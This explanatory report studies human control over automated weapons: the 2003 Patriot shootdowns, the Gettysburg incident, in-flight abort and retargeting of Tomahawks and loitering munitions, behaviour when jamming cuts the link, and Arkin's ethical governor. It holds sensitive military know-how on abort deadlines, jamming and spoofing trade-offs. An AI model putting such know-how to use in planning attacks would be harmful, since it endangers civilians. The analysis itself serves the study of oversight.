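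The abort command remained available after the launch, but nobody used it in time. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence by then to terminate the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He is probably right about the blame, since the launch crew believed they had fired at a ballistic missile, and an operator needs strong evidence that there is no missile before calling off such a shot. But if the board was right about the evidence, the design has a further fault, because headquarters received information that could have saved the pilot and nobody was prompted to act on it.

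### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet could match them | Interference created a missile that did not exist |
| Communication | The jet's IFF was silent, and the battery had no direct link to headquarters | The director meant "prepare", but his order had the effect of "fire" |
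| Training | Drills covered generic threats but not false alarms | The director did not know, or did not recall, how standby and automatic mode interacted |
| Default settings | Doctrine favoured firing early over waiting | In automatic mode, a ready launcher needed no further approval |

The faults need different fixes. An IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, as the RAF board concluded. It would probably not have prevented the April launch, because a phantom missile cannot reply to an IFF interrogation. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved Lieutenant White either. A "fire" command separate from the command to ready a launcher might have saved him, but not the Tornado.

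The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, added a statistical explanation. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With some 60 batteries deployed, their radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootings. The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for conditions with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

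Crews also had to notice the rare error after long periods in which nothing happened. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded from his review of Patriot operations that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They lose track of the situation while the machine does the work, and need time to catch up when it goes wrong. He argues that more automation often requires more expertise, because operators must understand how the software reaches its decisions to know when to overrule it. The Army had instead taught rote drills, which left crews as poor as the software at handling unfamiliar situations.

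### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, reacted first. After the F/A-18 shooting, it barred the units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of these missiles. The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

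The Defense Science Board asked for a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control of major system actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and a fix for Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises long before the war. British recommendations included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a Tornado cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that implementation was under way.

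By 2017 the Army had made some of the changes. According to Hawley, it had added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

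### The Gettysburg's two missiles

Human approval did not guarantee safety either. In December 2024, the captain of the USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two returning F/A-18s. Investigators blamed his decision most but also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Patriot crew had made a similar mistake with the Tornado in 2003.

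Both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. *Five minutes of chaos* and The War Zone's article both draw on the Navy's published investigation, and neither reports an attempt to abort either missile in flight, although redactions in the public version could conceal one. The first jet's crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected. The second crew lit their afterburners and were ready to eject when the missile's motor burned out. It passed behind them and fell into the sea. The accounts do not establish whether the evasive flying caused the miss.

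At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the Gettysburg had labelled a cruise missile. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had the information and the time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Stopping the second shot was a lot to expect if the available time is counted from the legal officer's observation, because an order then had at most about a minute to reach the ship. The expectation is more reasonable if the available time includes the preceding hours, when the ship's data link and IFF equipment were visibly failing.

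Some naval interceptors do respond to a late correction. In a June 2017 test, a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor started its self-destruct sequence, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. The Gettysburg fired a different missile, the SM-2, so the test does not show that its crew had the same option. It does illustrate the drawback of an easy abort command, since one wrong label made the interception fail.

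The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its Aegis combat system, including an IFF problem that officials also found on other ships. It has also started 15 training initiatives.

### Whether fast attacks justify veto mode

The best argument for veto mode is a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than people can review. At the hypothetical rate of 15 seconds per track used earlier, an operator with one minute can review four. If 20 missiles arrive together, approval mode lets the other 16 through unless something else stops them. Hawley has doubts about automation but accepts that such attacks require it. He also warns that a crew who distrust the system and interfere too much can lose the battle.

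There were nine missiles in 30 days of the war in Iraq, an average of about one every three days, which would usually leave a crew free to concentrate on a single track. A short flight time can still rule out careful review, but that is a reason to use veto mode only if the system's classifications are good enough.

Patriot made 11 engagements in 2003 by Hawley's count, nine against enemy missiles and two that killed friendly airmen. This gives a rough estimate of 0.82 for the probability *p* that a track it engaged was hostile. By the earlier inequality, *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, firing by default does less expected harm if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But with only 11 cases, the true *p* could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.48 to 0.98, so the break-even figure could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 40.

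Pooling the cases also hides a difference between threats. Nine of the ten tracks that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles really were ballistic missiles. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and letting one through could have been disastrous, so firing by default is defensible against that threat. In these accounts, Patriot engaged only one track as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. One error can't establish a rate, but it is a poor basis for firing by default at anything that resembles a descending jet.

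During a large attack, a commander could approve automatic fire against ballistic missiles only, for a limited period, after which the battery would return to approval mode. This would keep the speed of veto mode for the attacks that need it, and a person would decide before the salvo instead of before each shot. The restriction alone would not have saved the F/A-18, because the phantom missile the battery engaged was in the permitted class, so the system should also require a second sensor to confirm a track where time allows. Every crew and headquarters would also need to see which mode each battery was in. The tactical director's order to bring launchers to ready is a good test case for Directive 3000.09's rule on clear interfaces.

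A system could also reduce its own authority when its sensors deteriorate. Under what Cowen and Williams call graceful degradation, the automation warns its operators that something is wrong and does less by itself, so that it does not fail suddenly. A battery without working IFF codes, for example, could fall back to approval mode and tell the crew why. But an enemy could then jam the sensors just before a large attack to force the battery to wait for human approval. A commander would therefore need the power to restore automatic fire, and would have to use it when the identification equipment was least reliable.

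Veto mode also depends on an operator who can recognise a bad shot. For about two decades, US rules had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot without clearly defining it, and in Hawley's experience developers and users thought little more than a "warm body" at the controls was enough. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An army that wants veto mode for its speed therefore has to train operators at length and keep experienced ones in their posts, and by his account the US Army had done neither by 2017.

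## Calling off or retargeting a weapon in flight: Tomahawk and loitering munitions

A Patriot interceptor reaches its target so quickly that its abort command helps only if someone doubts the shot immediately. Slower weapons leave more time. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and a loitering munition can circle for 20 minutes to several hours before it dives. If the weapon still accepts commands, its operators can use that time to find and correct a mistake. They lose this ability when the radio link fails, and an enemy has good reason to disrupt it.

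### Redirecting a Tomahawk

Early Tomahawks were fire-and-forget missiles, each with a single planned target. The Block IV, which entered US Navy service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, the Navy can switch the missile in flight to any of 15 stored targets or send it to any GPS coordinates. The missile can also loiter over an area until a target appears. The Navy can also retarget the newer Block V in flight.

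Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2005, Lieutenant Byrnes, strike warfare officer of the destroyer USS Stethem, described the command path for redirecting a Tomahawk in flight. A tasking authority decides that a missile should change course, and a missile controller designated by the Tomahawk strike coordinator transmits the order. The controller can first request the missile's status, which includes its estimated distance and time to the target, its probability of destroying the target and the results of its built-in tests. The controller then has three ways to redirect the missile.

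| Order | What the missile does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flex | Switches to an alternative that planners stored before launch | The order must arrive before the branch point, where the two routes separate |
| Retarget | Follows a new route to a new target | Someone has to plan the route while the missile is flying |
| Aimpoint update | Flies straight to new coordinates | The missile ignores enemy defences, terrain height and airspace restrictions |

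The aimpoint update suits a target that may soon move, but it has the fewest safeguards. Someone has to check separately that no hill or friendly aircraft lies on the straight line to the new target.

*Tomahawk Asymmetric & Time Sensitive Strike*, a Navy briefing by Thumm (2009), shows how many people can take part in controlling a missile in flight. The plan for one test flight called for three senders to message the missile. The firing ship requested a status report, another control station sent a flex order, and the US Third Fleet sent an aimpoint update. Special forces in the field had measured the new coordinates on satellite and drone images. The missile, which carried an inert warhead, attacked the point they had chosen.

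That missile also sent a scheduled status report every ten minutes. At an assumed speed of 240 metres a second, it would fly 144 kilometres between reports, so a controller should request a new report before redirecting it.

The controller can be on a different continent from the missile. In a test that Aerospace Testing International describes, a missile sent back an image and loitered until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aimpoint on an island off California. Hitting a moving target takes more messages. Druce, Grebe and Brewer (2018), in *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*, report that an unmodified Block IV Tomahawk intercepted a moving ship in January 2015, using a system that sent it aimpoints along an intercept course. These tests show that the link can work on a range, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform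 against an enemy trying to block it.

A Tomahawk cannot return and land if its strike is called off. David Silvia of the Naval Undersea Warfare Center wrote in a 2005 briefing, *Decision Support for Time Critical Strike*, that such weapons, unlike drones, "cannot be recalled". The missile can loiter, but only for "about an hour at most", according to the National Academies' *2002 Assessment of the Office of Naval Research's Air and Surface Weapons* (2002). Byrnes's list of orders does not include a separate abort command. A controller could still spare the original target by sending the missile to crash at coordinates in the sea or on empty ground, so abandoning a Tomahawk attack may in practice mean redirecting the missile.

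### Waving off a loitering munition

The command path for a small loitering munition is much shorter, because one soldier can watch the video, decide and send the command. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises a tablet controller with a "wave-off" feature to cancel an attack and a "recommit" feature to start another. For the larger Switchblade 600, Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* reports the company's claim that a person must complete an arming sequence before an attack. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) relays the claim that the operator can abort if civilians appear near the target, then attack the same target or a different one.

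Harop, a larger munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies by itself to a loitering area while an operator periodically checks its position and status. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) puts the range of its two-way data link at about 200 kilometres. An operator controlling several Harops can pick one to search for a target and attack it. IAI claims in *HAROP* (2025) that the operator can abort the attack. The munition can then go back to loitering until its fuel runs out.

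The manufacturers are vague about how late an operator can abort an attack. AeroVironment claims that an operator can cancel "within seconds of impact", and the reference page *Switchblade 300* puts the limit at four seconds, which is a rough guide at best. IAI told Janes that the operator of its smaller Mini Harpy can stop the attack "at any stage", but this can't be literally true because a diving munition needs time and space to turn.

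Suppose a munition is diving vertically at 100 metres a second and can turn with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, or about 2 g. The tightest circle it can fly has a radius of *v*²/*a* = 100²/20 = 500 metres. To level out before it hits the ground, it must start turning at least 500 metres up, five seconds before impact. If a command to turn away takes effect later, the munition will crash but may still miss the target. With two seconds left, it would land about 40 metres from the target, and with one second left, only about 10.

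An abort therefore has two deadlines, an earlier one for saving the munition and a later one for sparing the people near the target. The later deadline depends on the warhead. A miss of 40 metres may be enough to spare them with the Switchblade 300, whose charge is comparable to a 40 mm grenade, but not with a much larger weapon. A useful test report would give both deadlines, measured from when the operator presses the button.

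### Why redirecting is harder

An operator can redirect a weapon only while it has enough fuel and a feasible route to the new target, and that chance can disappear long before the last moment to abandon the attack. For example, a cruise missile might have fuel for 100 kilometres and a target 60 kilometres ahead when a more important target appears 80 kilometres directly behind it. If the missile turns at once, it can reach the new target with fuel for 20 kilometres to spare. But every kilometre it flies forward uses a kilometre of fuel and adds a kilometre to the return trip, so after 10 kilometres it can only just get there. If the missile flies at 240 metres a second, the operator has about 42 seconds to redirect it but more than four minutes to abandon the original attack.

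Identifying the new target also uses fuel. In Silvia's example, a drone finds a mobile missile launcher, the Navy fires a Tomahawk at it, and a later pass of the drone shows that the launcher has gone. Software works out where the launcher could have driven and plans a search. The controller then checks the Tomahawk's position and fuel and lets it loiter until the drone finds the launcher again. If the search takes too long, the missile runs out of fuel.

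Legal approval for one target does not carry over to another. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. A controller can do this without finding another target. Before the missile is redirected, someone must judge whether the new target is military and whether striking it would cause excessive civilian harm.

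One redirection can also require others. In 1995, engineers at Johns Hopkins University described prototype software for controlling Tomahawks after launch (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*). If a missile failed, the software searched for another to replace it. But diverting that missile could leave its own target uncovered, which might require another diversion or a new launch. The software therefore ranked the options, preferring those with no extra launches, few diversions and missiles taken from low-priority targets.

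The prototype worked in approval mode. LoPresto and colleagues also planned a veto mode, in which the highest-ranked option would go ahead unless the operator objected. They suggested that it might suit important targets or missiles close to a branch point, where a late answer would be useless. A veto mode is reasonable for stored alternatives that commanders approved before launch, if that approval is still current, but it would be reckless for coordinates that arrived a minute ago, because the operator's silence would authorise an attack on a target that nobody had checked.

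The engineers also worried that operators would mistake a recommended diversion for one that had already happened, so they moved recommendations off the map and into separate panels. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on designing such displays, points out that in-flight retargeting required an entire system of human control where none had existed. (Experiments on people who supervise these missiles come later.)

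Abandoning or redirecting a weapon in flight can leave debris or a live warhead on the ground. A Tomahawk weighs 3,330 pounds with its booster, and one that comes down early still has a lot of fuel. That fuel is also a hazard, and Defense Update mentions a plan to use what is left over as an extra explosive. An unexploded warhead can injure whoever finds it, and one that explodes in the air scatters fragments over the ground below. Planners should therefore choose a crash area before launch, while they still have time to check who lives there.

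### What the weapon does when the link fails

If no command can get through, the weapon does whatever it was set to do when it loses contact, and an enemy can trigger that behaviour by jamming the link. IAI claims that Harop resists satellite-navigation jamming, but this resistance only helps the munition to know where it is, not to receive an abort command.

Drones already in use show the main options when the link to the operator fails. Ukraine's best medium-range strike drones switch to backup navigation, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). A small drone from the American company Skydio alerts its pilot and tries to reconnect for a period the operator can set, as part of an automatic return procedure. Under the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, the Shadow surveillance drone stays inside its assigned airspace.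 It can also stop its engine and release a parachute, but only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground.

| Response | Best suited to | Main danger | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The last seconds of an attack that a person has approved | Nobody can stop a strike that has become wrong | The attack goes ahead, but without an abort command |
| Loiter or return | A weapon with fuel to spare and a link that may recover | An armed weapon runs out of fuel over people or flies back to its own side | A delay, and possibly a failed attack |
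| Self-destruct or end the flight | A weapon over sea or empty land | Debris, a damaged warhead and the loss of the weapon | A failed attack |

Returning to the operator is a good default for a camera drone but a poor one for most munitions, because a live warhead could endanger the soldiers it flies back to. Self-destruction is safe only in a suitable place, and the weapon may have to fly there without help.

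The best response to a lost link also depends on whether the operator has already approved the target. Before approval, the weapon should loiter and then end its flight in the crash area. After approval, the case for continuing is strong in the last few seconds before impact and weaker the more flight time remains. A designer could have the munition continue if it loses the link less than five seconds before impact and turn away if it loses it earlier, but early jamming could then defeat the attack.

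### Ukraine's drones after target lock

In Ukraine, jamming has made it attractive to let drones continue an attack after the pilot loses contact. *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports that both sides use millions of drones a year and that jamming often brings them down before they reach their targets. Developers responded with terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack. It locks onto the target's image in the drone's camera and can keep the drone flying towards the target without the pilot. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones.

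Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. A pilot who picks a target on the screen and locks onto it has made that decision. The pilot may still be able to change it while the link holds, but if jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't abandon or redirect the attack and may not be able to see whether the drone is still following the right object.

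The lost time can be considerable. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the lock-on range of drones with onboard target recognition at up to 2 kilometres, which a drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour would cover in 72 seconds. If the chance of a civilian walking into the blast area were 1% in any ten seconds, it would be about 7% over the whole approach, compared with 0.5% over the last five seconds. The chance would be much lower along an empty trench line and could be much higher on a village street.

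The software can also make mistakes after the pilot has lost contact. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* quotes people in the industry who admit that the software often needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions. If the lock shifts from an army truck to the van beside it, the drone is attacking a target the pilot did not approve. But a jammed drone without terminal guidance may also come down in the wrong place, so the guidance could reduce some risks to civilians even though it removes the abort command. Comparing these risks would require data on where both kinds of drone land when they miss.

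Some long-range drones routinely take over from the operator. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, with software that identifies military equipment in live video. If the operator has not chosen a particular vehicle before the switch, they have decided only on a place or a type of target, and the software selects the vehicle. This gives the operator less control than locking onto a chosen vehicle, although officials could describe both as a human decision to strike.

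American manufacturers are moving in the same direction. AeroVironment claims "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats" for its new Switchblade 400, according to Seapower (2025). The US Army gave the company a prototype award for the weapon in 2026. *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists autonomous detection, classification and target recognition among the weapon's features, but not elimination. Buyers should find out whether "elimination" means the munition can attack without approval or only that it can steer itself to a target the operator has chosen.

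### The security cost of a command link

The best argument against a permanent command link is that an enemy can exploit it as well as jam it. The enemy can track the signal from a munition that sends back video, and the operator's transmitter may reveal the operator's position. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that Russian forces have intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian attack drone. The greatest danger is spoofing, in which the enemy imitates the operator, because a weapon that accepts false coordinates could attack its own side.

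Militaries and manufacturers take these risks seriously. The Navy's control system for Tomahawk went through trial cyber attacks, according to Defense Update, and AeroVironment claims that an encrypted link makes Switchblade's signals harder to intercept (Army Technology's *AeroVironment begins US Army's Switchblade Block 10C production*). But encryption doesn't stop jamming, and it can't help if the network's operator blocks the user. In early 2026 Russia was using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to fly drones at scale. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and this soon degraded Russia's strikes on supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

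During the final approach, the munition could keep only a link for abort commands. It would switch off its video transmitter and listen for a short message containing a code calculated from a secret key, the munition's number and the time. An enemy without the key could not forge the message or reuse an old one. If an enemy did manage to forge an abort command, it would only waste a munition, whereas a forged command to redirect it could kill friendly troops.

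A short message is also harder to jam. Suppose a steering link carries 20,000 bits a second, and an abort message contains 100 bits that the transmitter spreads over one second. With the same power and bandwidth, each bit of the abort message has 200 times as much energy, so a jammer needs roughly 200 times the power to jam it. However, the operator has one second less to decide because the message takes that long to send.

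The reply is convincing about the abort command itself, but an operator without video needs another way to see that a bus has arrived. A second drone or a soldier with a view of the target could provide it, though the drone would need its own link. The operator also gets no confirmation that the munition has received the abort. If a jammer is powerful enough to block even the short message, the munition still needs a default action. On a short approach to a military position, it could reasonably continue. If the approach lasts more than a minute and ends in a town, it should turn away, and the army that fired it should accept losing some munitions to jamming.

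## Checking a strike against coded rules: Arkin's ethical governor

When a jammer cuts a munition off from its operator, only the munition's own software can still call off the attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed software that could do this, called an "ethical governor". It tests each of a robot's proposed attacks against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that would break them. Arkin's team published the governor's logic in enough detail to follow step by step.

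According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project in 2006, and the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years for it. He set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's conclusions, which the security technologist Schneier reprints in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin's team later built a prototype and tested it in simulation, but it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system.

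Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that as people move "further downstream" in the decisions of autonomous systems, the machines must keep to moral standards. Arkin's standard is the average human soldier, not perfection. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, from Dakota Digital Academy, traces his low opinion of that standard to a US Army study from the Iraq war, in which troops reported committing or witnessing a "staggering" number of war crimes. A robot has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

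### How the governor tests an attack

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin took the name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. The governor works before a weapon fires, unlike runtime assurance, in which a monitor interrupts an action already under way.

The governor first turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the commander has authorised attacks). The sensors give each identification a certainty, λ, and the target counts as identified only if λ reaches a threshold, τ, that planners choose before the mission.

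It then compares these statements with two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids an attack, for instance on a target near a cultural landmark. An obligation requires one, for instance on any enemy convoy in the kill zone. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, while the rules for a particular mission go into its short-term memory. Arkin told Robohub that much of the work rests on first-order predicate logic, though the prototype made do with simpler true-or-false formulas. If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the prohibitions that an attack might violate and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations that might require it, the test is:

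permission = *A* ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". *A* is true if a commander has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. The robot may therefore attack only if the target has been identified, the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. A single violated prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations require it.

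The last condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody is obliged to make. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, defend it because it requires someone to write down beforehand which targets the robot must engage, which makes responsibility easier to assign. But under this condition, if an obligation applies and no prohibition does, the governor has no rule for withholding an attack that seems unwise.

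An attack that passes this test must also keep collateral damage within an acceptable limit. Planners rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and the governor looks up the most collateral damage allowed for that rating: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. Arkin's team invented these limits for its demonstrations.

The governor searches for an acceptable attack, starting with the most effective weapon. It considers each position from which that weapon could destroy the target, discards those that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" from the rest, counting casualties and damaged buildings. If the lowest estimate is within the limit, the attack goes ahead from that position. If not, the governor tries a less effective weapon. When no weapons remain, the robot holds fire.

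### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the team's simulations, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds a small enemy convoy. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy has a military necessity of 2. The proposed attack goes through these steps:

1. The drone's control software proposes to attack, as the team had programmed it to do for every enemy it identified.
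2. The governor records that it has identified the target and that the convoy is inside a kill zone.
3. It finds no violated prohibition. The hospital is nearby, but the convoy is the target.
4. It finds an obligation that applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
5. It tries the GBU-12. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out, and others would damage the apartment building, which is too much for a target of this importance.
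6. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It counts this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

The governor worked as its designers intended, and a human planner might well have chosen the same position. But the search stopped at the first weapon that met the limit, so it never reached the Hellfires. In the simulation's invented figures, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying such a convoy and can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the four missiles' chances are independent, firing all of them would have a 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% chance of destroying the convoy, and would probably spare the taxi if it is more than 20 feet away.

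Programmers could easily make the search compare every weapon. They would then have to specify how much of the drop from 90% to 59% they would accept to save a taxi driver. The search also covers weapons and positions but not time, so it cannot find the option of waiting ten minutes to see whether the taxi leaves.

### Who accepts responsibility, and who can override

Before a mission, a second component called the responsibility advisor shows the operator what the robot will be obliged and forbidden to do. In the prototype, it first checks the operator's authorisation and date of training. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has approved and reads the mission's obligations one at a time, with real cases for comparison, ticking a box for each. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept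 responsibility.

After that, the robot needs no approval for individual attacks. If the operator is silent, the robot fires when the governor permits it and holds fire otherwise. The operator can reverse either result.

| Governor | Operator | Result | What the override requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Does nothing | Robot holds fire | |
| Refuses | Overrides | Robot can fire | Two people, a review of each violated rule, and a report to higher authorities |
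| Permits | Does nothing | Robot fires | |
| Permits | Overrides | Robot holds fire | One person, with immediate effect |

Arkin and colleagues put the burden on the person who wants to fire. The operator and, ideally, an immediate superior must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must also read and tick off an explanation of why the attack would break each rule. The system then sends a message to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. A defence ministry would probably remove this feature first. An operator can stop an attack from the console without reading anything first. The system displays the obligations that the operator is neglecting, but this does not delay the stop.

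The reason for the difference is that wrongly forcing an attack could be a war crime, while wrongly stopping one means losing a target. Arkin and colleagues suggest leaving out the power to override a refusal, so that "the system can only err on the side of not firing". They kept it as an option because the philosopher Michael Walzer accepts that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. In their view, only people may make that choice, and a robot should refuse an unlawful order as a soldier should. Once people override its refusal, the robot counts as an extension of them and no longer as autonomous.

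This asymmetry suits a drone hunting convoys better than a ship under attack. In the 2017 interceptor test described earlier, a sailor mistakenly marked an incoming target as friendly. A governor would have blocked fire on that target, and a captain with 9 to 15 seconds would hardly have time to find a second person and review the rules. A defensive system might need a faster way to correct a wrong label, which is a narrower power than permission to ignore a rule.

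Arkin and colleagues combine the operator's override with the governor's decision through an exclusive OR, so the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, so the robot holds fire. A bus then parks beside the target, and the governor, which repeats its tests continually, withdraws permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses that refusal, and the robot can fire even though the operator meant to stop it. The formula alone does not prevent this, but the two-person rule should if the software treats the change as a new override.

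Two separate commands would be safer. If *G* is the governor's permission, *R* a release by two people and *S* a stop by one, the robot could fire only when:

(*G* ∨ *R*) ∧ ¬*S*

A stop command then always means stop, whatever the governor does next. The Patriot crews of 2003 needed a similar separation, because an order to ready a launcher could also be an order to fire. Neither version lets the operator redirect the robot to another target, but the governor can change the weapon or the release position, or request a new plan from the mission planner.

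There is little evidence on how people would use any of this. In the feasibility test of the responsibility advisor, an experimenter pretended to be a new user and checked whether the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. They did, but this tested only the display. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments on whether the advice makes people more likely to follow the laws of war.

### Where coded rules fail

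Critics doubt that software can weigh civilian lives against military advantage, as the legal principle of proportionality requires. The governor avoids much of this problem by leaving most of the moral judgment to people, through a planner's rating of the target and a table of limits. The software then does the arithmetic. Someone has to decide whether a convoy rates a 2 or a 3 and how many deaths count as "low" damage. A later review can at least find these choices in the software, whereas a pilot's judgment may leave no record.

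Surrender is easy to write into the rules but hard to detect. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The system must first distinguish, from camera images, a man raising his hands in surrender from one shielding his eyes. The responsibility advisor's second test scenario came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew received an order to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules, but a robot on that mission would also have had to recognise that the man was wounded and out of the fight.

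This is part of a wider problem, because the rules act only on what the sensors report. The robot holds fire if λ is too low, so the governor guards against doubt about the target. It offers no such protection when the sensors are wrong with high confidence, or when they miss a protected building, because the statement that would trigger the prohibition never appears. In the case of the Tornado in 2003, a governor that received the label "anti-radiation missile" would have had an obligation to fire and no prohibition against it.

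More rules don't help if they all use the same data. Suppose a drone fails to recognise one protected building in 20, and its software proposes 200 attacks close to such buildings. The governor would block about 190 and let about 10 through, recording each of those 10 as compliant. A second source of information that misses the same proportion, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the expected number from 10 to 0.5. Arkin's design allows for such a source, since the governor can draw on the military's wider intelligence network.

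Arkin replies that future robots may distinguish combatants from civilians better than people can, even in the confusion of battle. This is a forecast, and the Ukrainian target-recognition software described in the last section still makes mistakes. His better reply is that a robot can wait. If the identification is too uncertain, the robot can move closer or look from another angle, at a risk no commander should ask a soldier to take just for a clearer view.

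The Dakota Digital Academy essay adds that some identifications are much easier than others. A missile confined to a small area may only have to distinguish a tank from a car, whereas a robot at a checkpoint has to assess people. According to the essay, a drone with Arkin's governor would not have attacked the Doctors Without Borders hospital that US forces bombed in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, because planners would have loaded the hospital's coordinates as a no-fire area. This is plausible and a strong point in the governor's favour, but the drone would need the right coordinates and an accurate reading of its own position, which an enemy can interfere with.

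The same essay accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation on a battlefield. It proposes supplementing the rules with machine learning, so that a robot acquires moral habits from examples, as a child does. Arkin objects that people could not inspect what such a robot had learned, get a proper justification from it or reliably predict what it would do. The essay answers that people are also unpredictable and often invent their reasons afterwards. Arkin has the better case when it comes to designing an override, because an operator who is thinking of reversing a refusal needs to know which rule the attack would break, and a system with coded rules can display that in one line.

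An override could also undermine the governor entirely. The two people who must agree to it are an operator and, ideally, that operator's commander. They probably understand the battle in the same way and want to win it. Arkin's safeguards, such as the message to the lawyers, would discourage casual use but would not stop a command that had decided to ignore the rules.

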